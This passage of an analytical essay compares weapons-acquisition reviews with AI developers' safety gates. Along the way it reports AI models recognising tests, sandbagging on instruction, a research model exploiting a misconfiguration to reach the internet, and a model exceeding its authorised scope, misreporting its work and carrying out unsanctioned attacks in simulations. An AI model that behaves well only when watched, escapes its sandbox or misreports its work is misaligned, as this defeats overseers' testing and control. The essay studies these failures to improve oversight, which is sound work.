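Thirty thousand tests may consist of 300 situations that the developer ran 100 times each. If the model always does the same thing in a given situation, the developer has effectively run 300 tests, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Failures in real use can also happen at the same time, because every user has a copy of the same model. A flaw might cause no harm for weeks, until somebody publishes a way to trigger it and thousands of people try it on the same afternoon.

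Users also do things that testers did not think of. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that no tester can bring out everything a model can do the way the internet will after release, so developers should set their thresholds on the assumption that others will get further than they did. If the public used a model 10 million times a day, the first day alone would bring more than 300 times as many uses as a developer's 30,000 tests. Some of those users would be attackers looking for the one request that works, and an average failure rate is a poor guide to what they will find.

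The hardest problem is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Researchers have seen models show signs of this, and OpenAI's guidelines for training runs include it. Astra succeeded in underperforming when instructed to, which shows that it can do so but not that it tends to. Even so, a reviewer who relies on a clean record needs some evidence that the model would also behave well outside a test.

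Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of its tests and always behaves well in those, so that only the other 10 percent show how it acts in real use. A developer with 30,000 clean tests then has 3,000 useful ones, and the bound rises to 1 in 1,000. If the 30,000 tests also cover only 300 situations, and the model recognises nine in ten of those situations, the developer has the equivalent of 30 useful tests and the bound rises to about 1 in 10. A model that recognised every test could pass any number of them without showing how it behaves elsewhere.

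Developers can reduce this problem by making tests harder to tell apart from real work, for example by replaying tasks that staff have given to a model. They can also watch real use, which is one more reason to begin with a small trial.

### What to ask for at each stage

Before a large training run, a reviewer can reasonably demand evidence about the protections, the training tasks and earlier, smaller models, but not proof that the finished model will be safe. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest run on hold while it waited for evidence of alignment from smaller runs. The developer should also write down what it expects the new model to be able to do, and how it expects the model to behave at set points in the run. When the developer tests a saved copy of the model, the reviewer can compare the results with this forecast. A forecast that turns out badly wrong is a good reason to stop,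 even if the model has not yet done anything dangerous.

A small staff trial needs more evidence about the model, but less than a public release does. Suppose 100 employees each give the model 50 tasks a day. If the model has passed 3,000 varied tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, which means fewer than five failures a day across 5,000 tasks. A team could investigate each one. That would be enough only if no single failure could do serious damage, so the reviewer should also ask to see how often the monitor misses misconduct that testers have planted. Company rules may not require any of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to California and EU rules, applies its risk assessment to externally deployed models, but to internal ones only in some cases.

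When the developer wants to extend the trial to the whole company, the reviewer can ask for operational evidence, which should include the number of sessions, the number and severity of failures, and how staff discovered each one. OpenAI's account of its long-running model left out the number of sessions, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model failed. If staff found most failures by accident, the monitor is probably missing others.

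Before outside release, the reviewer should also want results from testers who do not work for the developer and chose their own methods, because they are less likely to share the developer's blind spots. A release to selected partners can then provide evidence about users who differ from the developer's staff. For general release through the developer's own service, the reviewer can also rely on monitoring and the ability to withdraw the model.

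A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to prove more. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing requests, so evidence that monitoring and refusals work is nearly irrelevant. The reviewer needs evidence that the model would be safe enough without either.

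## How reviews turn into paperwork

Lists of required evidence tend to grow. By 2013 the Pentagon's list for Milestone B had 49 requirements, most of them sensible responses to past failures. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015) measured how much work the requirements took and how useful officials found the results.

### Two years of documents

GAO surveyed 24 program managers whose weapons had reached Milestone B or C since 2010. They had needed an average of more than two years to complete the documents for their latest milestone. The writing alone took about 5,600 staff days per program, or more than 20 years of one person's working time. GAO also asked the managers, their superiors and offices around the Secretary of Defense to rate each requirement. They rated only about half of the requirements as highly valuable. They valued the acquisition strategy and information about technology, cost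 and testing. They cared much less about a plan for putting identification numbers on parts, which one senior official thought unnecessary because contractors already number them.

Review took about half of the two years. Documents could pass through as many as eight levels of the department, and usually needed approval at each level before moving to the next. As many as 56 offices could review an Air Force acquisition strategy, some of them more than once. If each office independently had a 5 percent chance of asking for a change, there would be about a 94 percent chance that at least one would ask, and the program would then have to revise a document that nearly all the other offices had accepted.

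The program managers thought these reviews added high value to 10 percent of the documents, moderate value to 61 percent and less than moderate value to 29 percent. Their low ratings are weak evidence, because people rarely enjoy having their work checked. Their superiors gave similar answers, but they also wanted the weapons. One of the three service acquisition executives surveyed said staff reviews helped by making sure a document was adequate before senior people read it. GAO's sample also doesn't represent all programs. The time figures are more reliable than the ratings because they depend less on opinions of the reviewers.

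The paperwork is cheap compared with the weapons. If a staff member costs $200,000 a year, 5,600 days of writing costs less than $5 million, while the average large program in 2014 was expected to cost about $18 billion. The bigger problem is that the paperwork takes managers' attention away from contractors, engineering and risks.

### How requirements accumulate

The department's first acquisition policy, in 1971, was seven pages long and called for one key document to support decisions. As programs ran into trouble, officials and Congress added requirements on cost estimates, logistics, design reviews and technology maturity. GAO found that each new requirement addressed a known and serious weakness.

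Removing a requirement is harder than adding one. Requirements come from law or department policy, so a program manager cannot drop them. Congress or the department could, but whoever removes a requirement will get little credit for the time saved and much of the blame if the failure it was meant to prevent happens again. In 2011, the Pentagon's top acquisition official let the military services approve three documents themselves, which shortened the reviews, but programs still had to produce the documents. Even getting an exception takes work. A program to upgrade the F-22 fighter asked to skip 17 requirements and got permission for two.

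As the number of documents grows, reviewers have less time to check whether each one is true. A reviewer can see in a minute whether a plan has a section on corrosion, but may need weeks to find out whether the plan would prevent corrosion. Asking for another section also takes the reviewer almost no effort. The Pentagon official responsible for systems engineering had asked programs for short, specific engineering plans, yet one Navy program's plan grew from 100 pages to 243 because staff kept asking for more. Officials complained to GAO that nobody held these staff responsible for the delays they caused.

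The formal decision can also become separate from the documents. Nine programs averaged 55 briefings each in the roughly 18 months before Milestone B, and officials used these briefings to judge whether a program was ready. Much of the decision had probably been made before the decision authority's final meeting.

Settling a decision before the review meeting isn't necessarily bad. At Motorola Solutions, one of five companies GAO visited, the decision meeting lasted about 30 minutes because program staff had already met individually with the main decision makers to resolve their last concerns. But those people had the authority to decide. In a review chain with eight levels, a program can spend months satisfying people who lack that authority, and the person who has it may hear about a problem only after several offices have softened the wording.

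### The Constellation frigate

The Navy planned to buy up to 20 Constellation-class frigates for more than $22 billion. To reduce risk, it chose an Italian design that was already in service. In April 2020 it hired Fincantieri Marinette Marine to adapt the design and build the ships. In August 2022 the Secretary of the Navy certified to Congress that the basic and functional design, which fixes the ship's structure and the routes of its pipes and cables, was complete, and construction then began.

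GAO's *Navy Frigate* found that the functional design had not been complete by the standards of leading commercial shipbuilders, and was still incomplete more than a year later. GAO had also concluded that the Navy's approach met the legal requirement to certify the design, so the Navy could comply with a law meant to prevent early construction and still start building too early.

The Navy's measure of progress made this easier. The functional design consisted of 511 documents, and the program counted each one as 50 to 75 percent complete as soon as the shipbuilder submitted it, regardless of its content. Navy engineers told GAO that some documents arrived largely incomplete, and a few had no design content at all. The engineers thought the shipbuilder submitted these to meet contract deadlines.

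By February 2024 the Navy had approved 168 of the 511 documents, or 33 percent. If the shipbuilder had submitted all the others, the Navy's method would have put the design at 66 to 83 percent complete. The method would have counted the design as at least half finished even if the shipbuilder had submitted 511 empty documents.

Partial credit was a poor basis for approving construction, because the shipbuilder could improve the score without designing anything. Program officials argued that it showed progress better than marking work only as approved or not approved. That is reasonable for managing daily work, since a nearly finished drawing is more useful than one nobody has started. Construction was a clearer measure of progress, and by September 2023 the first ship was 3.6 percent built when it should have been 35.5 percent.

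The Navy later fixed the measure. Since August 2024, it has counted a design document only after approving it, according to the follow-up notes on GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024). The Navy also agreed with GAO's advice to finish the detailed design of each section of a ship before building that section. But it responded by adding an assessment of design completeness to its readiness review without requiring the design to be complete, so a reviewer could record that a section was only partly designed and still let construction begin.

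Navy officials say they confirmed in May 2025 that the design was mature, and in June that the program was ready to increase production. In September, three years after construction began, the program office reported that the functional design was 87 percent complete. In November the Navy cut the planned class from 20 ships to two and ended work on four of the six under contract. By mid-2026 it was considering canceling the remaining two and had told the shipbuilder to stop ordering material for them.

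The Navy attributes the cut to a change in strategy and a need for ships sooner. GAO calls it "a predictable outcome" of a plan that committed over $3.4 billion to six ships before their design was finished. Both explanations could be right, because a frigate that was on schedule might have survived the change in strategy. Better measurement could have given the Navy a clear reason to wait in 2022, before the yard started work, though it would not have made the Italian design easier to adapt. By July 2025, the changes to that design had made the ship more than 1,100 metric tons heavier than first estimated.

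The Navy now plans a different frigate based on a Coast Guard cutter, and officials say they will leave the hull unchanged. *Shipbuilder Behind Failed Constellation Class Wants Back Into The U.S. Navy Frigate Business* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Fincantieri hopes to build another frigate, as the Navy again looks for foreign designs that are "production ready". The Italian design was already in service when the Navy chose it, so a reviewer should ask how much the Navy intends to change any new design.

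### Whether fewer reviews mean faster weapons

The Pentagon's current leaders think the reviews cause much of the delay. Their November 2025 strategy followed an executive order to eliminate unnecessary acquisition rules. In a speech that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle," according to defence-industry.eu's *U.S. Navy cancels remaining Constellation frigates and shifts investment to quicker-build warships*.

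GAO's 2015 study gives this view some support. Officials told GAO that most programs using a shorter process for certain classified weapons needed only about two months for a milestone decision. Their managers reported through one intermediate official to a small board that made the decision. The F-16 fighter also did well with few reviews in the 1970s. But the classified programs had highly experienced staff, and the F-16's customer was willing to give up some performance to keep costs down. Programs like these might have gone well even with slower reviews.

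Shorter reviews would also save only a limited amount of time. If preparing for Milestones B and C takes two years each, that is four years of the 12-year average wait for a new weapon. Halving the preparation would save two years at most, and probably less, because engineers can keep working while other staff write the documents.

In its July 2026 assessment, GAO replied that the department had struggled to carry out earlier reforms meant to speed up development, which had stayed slow. The changes made since 2015 are a partial test of whether such reforms work. The follow-up notes on GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015) show that Congress moved most milestone decisions from the Secretary's office to the military services, which removed levels of review. The services adopted an electronic system meant to get documents reviewed within 14 days, and the Army found it could eliminate 17 percent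 of the documentation requirements it had added itself. Yet the average wait has since grown to more than 12 years. Nobody knows how long it would be without these changes, but they did not solve the problem.

Each service also chose one program to try a streamlined process. The Navy chose the MQ-25, an uncrewed aircraft that flies from carriers. By 2026 its first operational use was two and a half years late. Officials blamed trouble building the first test aircraft and qualifying parts, which shorter reviews would not have prevented. Many programs in the middle tier were exempt from most of the review process and also ran late.

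GAO had recommended these trials, and it closed the recommendation as implemented while they were still running, because the services had started and sustained them. GAO reasonably said the full effects would take years to appear, but it had already recorded in its own follow-up that the department took the recommended steps without showing that they saved any time.

The reformers are probably right that the department could drop many documents with little risk. The frigate case suggests keeping the few checks that directly test whether the work is ready, and making them harder to pass with paperwork alone. GAO similarly wants to keep the information that shows whether a program has clear requirements, realistic costs and a sound plan.

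GAO also explains why companies such as Honda and Motorola can manage with fewer reviews. Their managers lose sales and often income if a product fails, so they have good reason to report problems early. The Pentagon has weaker incentives to do so and needs reviews to compensate. AI developers are in between. They lose customers if a model doesn't work, but if it helps someone attack a hospital, the hospital bears much of the harm. A light commercial process is therefore better suited to deciding whether an AI system is useful than whether it is safe.

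### OpenAI's framework for regulators

AI companies are now producing legal paperwork too. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework is still the basis for managing the most serious risks. The new framework applies parts of that approach to specific legal duties.

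Much of the 20-page text reads like a compliance document. OpenAI wrote it to meet "baseline legal requirements", and its legal department decides which updates are needed and oversees them. The company "may" consult outside experts. The section on responsibility names the OpenAI companies that answer for compliance in the United States and Europe, but it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how deployment decisions work. The text also lists harmful manipulation as one of its four risk categories, although OpenAI is still at an early stage of working out how to assess it. This gap is a little like the frigate's unfinished design documents, except that OpenAI admits it.

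A compliance document can still be stricter than a voluntary one. OpenAI's compliance framework covers the risk of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework sets for severe harm. OpenAI must also write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This could be the framework's most useful requirement, because a reviewer can later check whether any of those conditions has occurred.

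For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its safety report if it has good reason to think its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. It will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That avoids duplicate work when the next model gets its own report, but people may keep using the old model after the new one is released.

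The text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can't show whether the company follows it. A regulator can easily check that a company has published a framework, but needs access to test results and internal decisions to know whether the framework changed anything. Published assessments often have the same limit. In the 2025 study of 12 companies' safety policies, for example, a company could have raised its score just by writing a better policy. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned OpenAI's conduct, but the framework was too ambiguous to settle it. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 are better evidence, because they delayed research the company wanted to do.

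### Signs of a working gate

Outsiders can learn more from a record of decisions than from a policy. The record should show how often reviews stopped a project and how often they changed one, for example by limiting who could use a model or sending it back for more training. Many of these changes will happen before the final meeting, as they did at Motorola, so they would not appear in its minutes.

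Dates can also show whether evidence will arrive in time to affect a decision. In July 2022, a month before the Navy approved construction of the frigate, the shipbuilder expected to finish 47 of the most important design documents by January 2023. GAO found that by October 2023 the list had grown to 70, of which 15 were finished. Anyone who compared the dates in July 2022 could have seen that important evidence would arrive after the decision. For an AI model, a reviewer could compare the date of each safety test with the date the company committed to a launch. If a test finishes after the company has promised customers the model, it can still stop the release, but only if the company is willing to break its promise.

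For each required document, a reviewer could also ask which decision it last changed. The answer would be harder to exaggerate than the ratings officials gave GAO. It should include changes the author made while writing, since drafting a plan for responding to a cyberattack may reveal a weakness before anyone else reads it. A document about a rare disaster may be worth keeping even if it has never changed anything. But if nobody can name a change after several years, the people who want to keep the requirement should have to explain why.

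The refusal rate is easy to publish but hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each develop 100 models, 20 of which have serious flaws.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models fixed before submission | 18 | 0 |
| Flawed models stopped by reviewers | 2 | 2 |
| Flawed models released | 0 | 18 |
| Refusal rate | 2% | 2% |

Company A's developers expect a serious review, so they find and fix most problems beforehand. Company B's reviewers miss most of the flawed models. Outsiders who see only the refusal rate cannot tell the companies apart. If Company A's developers also fixed the last two models, its refusal rate would fall to zero and its gate would look useless.

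An auditor could tell a working review from paperwork by comparing early test results with those of the versions developers finally submitted, and by counting serious flaws that appeared after approval. The auditor could also give reviewers a safety case containing a deliberate error and see whether they notice it. The comparison is possible only if the company keeps its failed test results. If it keeps only the final, successful ones, the auditor couldn't tell from them whether developers had fixed 18 models or none.

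## What happens to projects that fail a review

Even when a reviewer finds a serious flaw, someone must be willing to stop the project. Congress has tried to make cancellation the default for weapons programs whose costs grow too much, by requiring the Pentagon to cancel them unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that they should continue. The Secretary usually does. AI developers face no such law, but OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and withheld a model it had planned to sell, so there is now a small record of halted AI projects to compare with the weapons record.

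### The Nunn-McCurdy law

Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy sponsored the law in the early 1980s, after the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile had gone well over budget. At first it only required the Pentagon to report overruns to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, McCurdy assumed that the prospect of a bad public reaction would force officials to ask whether a program was still worth its price. Senator John Tower compared such late reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

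The law applies to the cost per weapon, including a share of development. It compares that cost with the original estimate, which usually dates from Milestone B, and with the latest revised one. Exceeding the limit set for either estimate counts as a breach.

| Breach | Growth over the current estimate | Growth over the original estimate | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | The Pentagon notifies Congress |
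| Critical | 25% | 50% | The Pentagon cancels the program unless the Secretary certifies it |

Congress added the original estimate as a second baseline in the 2006 defense act because the department could otherwise avoid a breach by revising its figures. If a missile's estimate has risen from $100 million to $140 million, a critical breach comes at $150 million measured against the original estimate, but would not come until $175 million if only the new one counted.

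The presumption of cancellation dates from 2009. To override it, the Secretary must certify that the program is essential to national security, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the program matters more than those whose funding will be cut to pay for it, and that its managers can control further cost growth. The department must then restructure the program and normally rescind its last milestone approval. Until the program passes that milestone again, its managers need the decision authority's permission for each new contract action.

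These are heavy consequences on paper. Between 2007 and 2015 there were 37 breaches, 24 of them critical. The Congressional Research Service names four programs that the Pentagon cancelled after a breach: a Navy missile defense program in 2001, an Army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008, and later a presidential helicopter and a set of Army radios. The last three account for one in eight of the critical breaches. POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group, compares four terminations with the 37 breaches. That comparison includes 13 breaches that never carried a threat of cancellation and, if it counts the same four programs, a cancellation from years before the period began.

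The law may still be useful even though few programs are cancelled under it. The Pentagon has ended other troubled programs without it, and some managers may control costs better because they fear a breach. Breaches have also become less common. They averaged about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). But the service's 2016 report found that few analysts credited the law with lower cost growth, and listed tight budgets and fewer new programs among the possible reasons for the drop in breaches.

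Some breaches don't justify canceling a program. The Pentagon once cut its order for a small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to use fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but development costs were spread over about half as many bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17 percent and the program had a significant breach. Managers can also adjust their plans to stay under the limit. One reportedly said that an attack helicopter program had cut its planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 to avoid a critical breach.

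Tower's complaint about timing still applies. Twenty of the 37 breaches came after production had begun. GAO noted in 2011 that a program has fewer options for restructuring at that stage. An honest reviewer may then find that finishing is cheaper than starting again.

### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is developing to replace the Minuteman III, which the United States has kept in underground silos since 1970. The program passed Milestone B in September 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Air Force told Congress in January 2024 that the cost per missile had risen by at least 37 percent, from $118 million to $162 million in 2020 dollars, which was a critical breach.

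After a six-month review, the Pentagon certified the program in July 2024, estimated the cost of a modified version at $141 billion, and rescinded the Milestone B approval. According to POGO, total costs had grown 81 percent. Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* says the department released no public report of the review. Outsiders therefore can't check why it believed that managers who had missed the first estimate by so much would keep to the next one.

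Losing the approval changed the program. Air Force officials had blamed the ground facilities for the extra cost, and the service now plans to build new silos instead of reusing old ones. The Army Corps of Engineers will reportedly manage some of that work in place of Northrop Grumman. GAO still listed basic deficiencies for the Air Force to correct before the new approval, including the lack of an integrated master schedule, which a program of this size might have been expected to have in 2020.

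But work on Sentinel never stopped. In April 2026, 21 months after the Pentagon rescinded the approval that is supposed to authorise full development, Northrop Grumman was producing rocket motors for the first flight tests and building a prototype silo. The Pentagon had asked Congress for another $4.6 billion for the following year. The Air Force was aiming for a new Milestone B decision by the end of 2026 and a first capability in the early 2030s, instead of 2029. It planned a test launch in 2027, although The Washington Times (2026) reported an expected first flight in March 2028, four years late.

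### Waivers at Milestone B

Officials can approve a program that falls short of a requirement by waiving that requirement. Under the Milestone B rules that Congress replaced in December 2024, the decision authority could waive, on national security grounds, the requirement that a program's technology be demonstrated in a relevant environment. The authority then had to give Congress the reasons in writing and check every year whether the program had since met the requirement.

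There doesn't seem to be a public count of these waivers, so it is hard to say whether they were rare. Even if they were, programs with immature technology could still have passed, because an official who interpreted "relevant environment" generously did not need a waiver. A 2017 RAND study of Air Force programs, which the Congressional Research Service cites, found that those with extreme cost growth had typically been approved too early at Milestone B.

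The present law, which has no waiver, makes exceptions harder to see. Officials who granted a waiver had to admit in writing that the program had missed a requirement. To approve the same program today, they only have to record that they considered its technology. The middle-tier programs that started with immature technology never needed a waiver either.

### Why officials rarely refuse

The wording of the Nunn-McCurdy certification explains part of the pattern. A badly run program can easily pass the test of being essential, because the country may need a nuclear missile even if this program is building one incompetently. When there is no substitute, refusing to certify the program looks like giving up the capability. The Congressional Research Service quotes Air Force officials as seeing no "viable" way to keep the Minuteman III going in the long term. GAO found in 2025 that the Air Force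 might operate it until 2050, with growing trouble over parts, so a substitute exists for a while. But Congress requires at least 400 intercontinental missiles to be on alert, and if the program were cancelled, the Air Force would depend on the old ones to comply.

Officials can refuse a program while still accepting the need for it, as they did with the Army's reconnaissance helicopter. The Army secretary, Pete Geren, defended the cancellation by saying the Army had a duty to find another way to give soldiers the same capability at the best price.

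Some legislators also have an economic reason to keep Sentinel. The program involves more than 600 facilities in five states, and Congress has required by law that the missiles be divided equally among three bases. If the program ended, those states would lose construction work and jobs, regardless of the cost per missile. The savings would go to the defense budget as a whole, so no particular town would notice them.

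An official who stops a missile program also causes an immediate delay, and everyone knows who caused it. If the missile would have failed, nobody sees the failure that the official prevented. So an official who weighed wrong refusals and wrong approvals fairly would still get more blame for the refusals.

### OpenAI's refusals in 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes a common commitment in company safety policies to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the protections are in place. OpenAI first paused development on safety grounds in the summer of 2026, and there were two more refusals by the end of September.

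| | August pause | September pause | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | A release planned for October |
| Why | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra was at the Critical level | A research model gained limited internet access | Worse results than its predecessor in two safety evaluations |
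| Condition for continuing | More evidence of alignment before the largest run | Confidence in additional safeguards | Work on the failings in later versions |
| Main cost | Engineering work, delayed research and more monitoring | 11 days of frontier training | A lost launch just before a developer conference |

OpenAI made all three decisions itself. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The US government was not pushing for a halt. In the week of the September pause, President Trump told reporters that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

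Only some of OpenAI's costs from August are public. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts estimated the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face breach cost between $4 million and $15 million. That excludes the research delays, which probably cost more. The two-week pause ended after OpenAI had hardened its research systems and extended its monitoring. For the largest run, the company asked for more evidence of alignment but didn't say how much, and eWeek noted that the company gave no restart date. Outsiders therefore could not tell when the run had met its condition.

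In August OpenAI wrote that it had designed its new controls so that one compromised service would not be enough to give a model unauthorised internet access. In September, a research model got limited access by exploiting a misconfiguration. OpenAI was still introducing the controls in August, so the model may have been running somewhere they did not yet apply. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, dates the incident to September 2, while other accounts date it to September 20. If the earlier date is right, the company took 18 days to stop.

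OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It then barred internet access from frontier training and restarted on October 1, so by its own judgment it met the condition. Three weeks later, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. This shows why a company's confidence is a weak condition, though it doesn't show that OpenAI restarted too early, since good testers usually find something. OpenAI could have strengthened the condition by having outside testers try to break the new safeguards before the restart.

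The refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra was different because OpenAI lost a product. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work to users (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). These failings are worse in a model that people intend to leave alone with a task. The news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

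This refusal was still easier than cancelling Sentinel, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and could keep selling it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had just found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Refusing 6.1 kept OpenAI from selling something worse than its current model, but didn't show that the current model was good enough.

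OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions while working on the failings, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the product line was delayed by roughly a month. The release doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed the problem. Judging that would require comparing 6.2's results on the two evaluations that 6.1 failed with GPT-6 Astra's results and with a pass mark that OpenAI had set beforehand.

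Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, because its competitors have strong incentives to release whatever they have. Those incentives are real, but the Nunn-McCurdy record shows that public officials can also be reluctant to refuse, at least when they want the product. OpenAI's three refusals in two months are better evidence of willingness to stop than exists for many weapons programs. However, the refusals were short, and none required the company to give up a capability permanently.

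### When a rival goes ahead

A company that refuses to approve its own model may see a competitor release a similar one. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards in that case, on conditions that include remaining more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 had a similar clause, on the reasoning that the company would then add little to the risk.

The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards protect nobody if people can go elsewhere. In a hypothetical case, a careful company's customers make 100,000 risky requests a month. With strict safeguards, its model gives harmful help on 1 in 1,000 of them, while a careless rival's model does so on 10 in 1,000. If the strict safeguards drive half of the requests to the rival, the two models together give 550 harmful answers a month. If the company instead relaxes its safeguards, so that its rate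 rises to 4 in 1,000, and keeps all its customers, its model gives 400. Relaxing is therefore safer in this case.

That result depends on how many customers would leave. If a tenth of the requests moved to the rival, staying strict would lead to 190 harmful answers and relaxing would lead to 400. In this example, the two choices would lead to the same number of harmful answers if a third of the requests moved. A company deciding whether to use its clause would have to estimate this share, and it would make more money if the estimate came out high.

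The clauses also protect less when several companies have them. If every careful developer may weaken its safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful one, the least careful one sets the standard for the whole industry. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than its rival, but how far it can weaken its safeguards still depends on that rival.

The appeal to a rival works much better for misuse than for a model's own misconduct. An attacker who can already get help from one model gains little from a second. But if a rival's model might break out of its test environment, running another model that might do the same adds to the danger without reducing the existing one. A clause that covered only misuse would keep most of the benefit. As written, appeals to a rival and to national security both let a project continue after a bad review for reasons unrelated to whether the project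 is sound.

### Decisions between yes and no

A reviewer who could only approve or refuse would approve too often, because refusing has such serious consequences. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists more options for the company's advisory group, from approving deployment to requesting further evaluation or stronger protections.

Restricted use can be worth approving even when full release is not. When the harm from a badly flawed model is 49 times the benefit of a sound one, the limit for full release is a 2 percent chance of a bad flaw, as calculated earlier. Suppose that giving the model to a few vetted users would bring 5 percent of the benefit but only 0.5 percent of the harm. The harm is then about five times the benefit, and the limit rises to about 17 percent. A reviewer who thought there was a 10 percent chance of a bad flaw should refuse full release and approve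 restricted use. The calculation fails if the model can do most of its damage with only a few users, for example by escaping from one user's computer.

Conditional passage lets some work continue while the developer fixes the rest. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI examined its paused research jobs one by one. It let some restart under new controls, required changes to others, and gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new systems. This approach is more precise than a general halt and keeps the people fixing the problem at work. Sentinel's restructuring was also a conditional passage, but the program kept its funding while the conditions remained unmet. A condition has more force if the developer loses something by missing it, such as access to computing power.

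If an approval expires after 60 days, the developer has to come back with evidence to renew it, whereas a worried reviewer would have to build a case for withdrawing a permanent one. Similarly, the Nunn-McCurdy law ends a program if the Secretary does nothing within 60 days of the cost report to Congress. Its weakness is that the Secretary can prevent this with a certification, so renewing an AI model's approval should require new test results and not only a signature.

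A reviewer can also send a project back for more evidence, as OpenAI did with its largest run. This is often the right decision when the problem is weak tests rather than bad results. But the reviewer should say which tests to run, what results would be good enough, and which results would end the project. Without a stated result that would end the project, a developer can keep resubmitting it until the reviewer gives in.

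## How reviewers come to side with the programs they review

Reviewer capture occurs when a reviewer comes to serve the interests of the program under review. Captured reviewers aren't necessarily weak or dishonest, and they may think they are being careful. The program may supply most of a reviewer's information, offer them a future job, or control their budget or access. Reviewers may also believe in the program's mission, or expect more blame for causing a delay than for missing a flaw.

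### How personal costs change a verdict

The comparison of mistakes that determines how much evidence to demand also shows how these pressures work. If passing a bad system costs A, blocking a good one costs B, and the probability of a serious flaw is p, blocking is the better choice when

p > B / (A + B)

The answer depends on whether A and B measure harm to society or to the reviewer. If a missed flaw does society 100 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the reviewer should block any system with more than about a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. If the two mistakes would do equal damage to the reviewer's own career, a self-interested reviewer will block a system only when that chance is above 50 percent. In the table, a wrong refusal does society 1 unit of harm and a missed flaw does 100.

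| Chance of a serious flaw | Expected cost to society of passing | Expected cost to society of blocking | Better for society | Better for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | About 1 | Pass | Pass |
| 10% | 10 | 0.9 | Block | Pass |
| 60% | 60 | 0.4 | Block | Block |

At a 10 percent chance of a flaw, passing the system harms society about 11 times as much as blocking it, but the reviewer is still personally better off passing it.

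A reviewer can have as much to lose from causing a delay as from missing a flaw, even though missed flaws are much more serious. Suppose that being blamed for a missed flaw would hurt a reviewer 50 times as much as being blamed for a delay. Everyone knows who caused a delay, but if investigators trace only one missed flaw in 50 back to the reviewer, the expected harm to the reviewer is the same. Reviewers can also be biased toward blocking. Critics argue that drug regulators block too much because the public notices people harmed by an approved drug more than people who died waiting for one.

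Career and budget pressure mostly makes blocking a system worse for the reviewer personally, while relying on the program for information lowers the reviewer's estimate of p, the chance of a flaw. If the true chance is 10 percent but the program's documents make it look like 0.5 percent, even a reviewer who cares only about society will pass the system, and changing the reviewer's pay or job security won't help.

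### What the FAA didn't know about the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers do much of the checking on its behalf. A 2019 review by NASA and aviation authorities from several countries found that an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees involved in this work. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX. Each plan set out how Boeing would show that a part of the aircraft met the rules.

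The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it act at lower speeds. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

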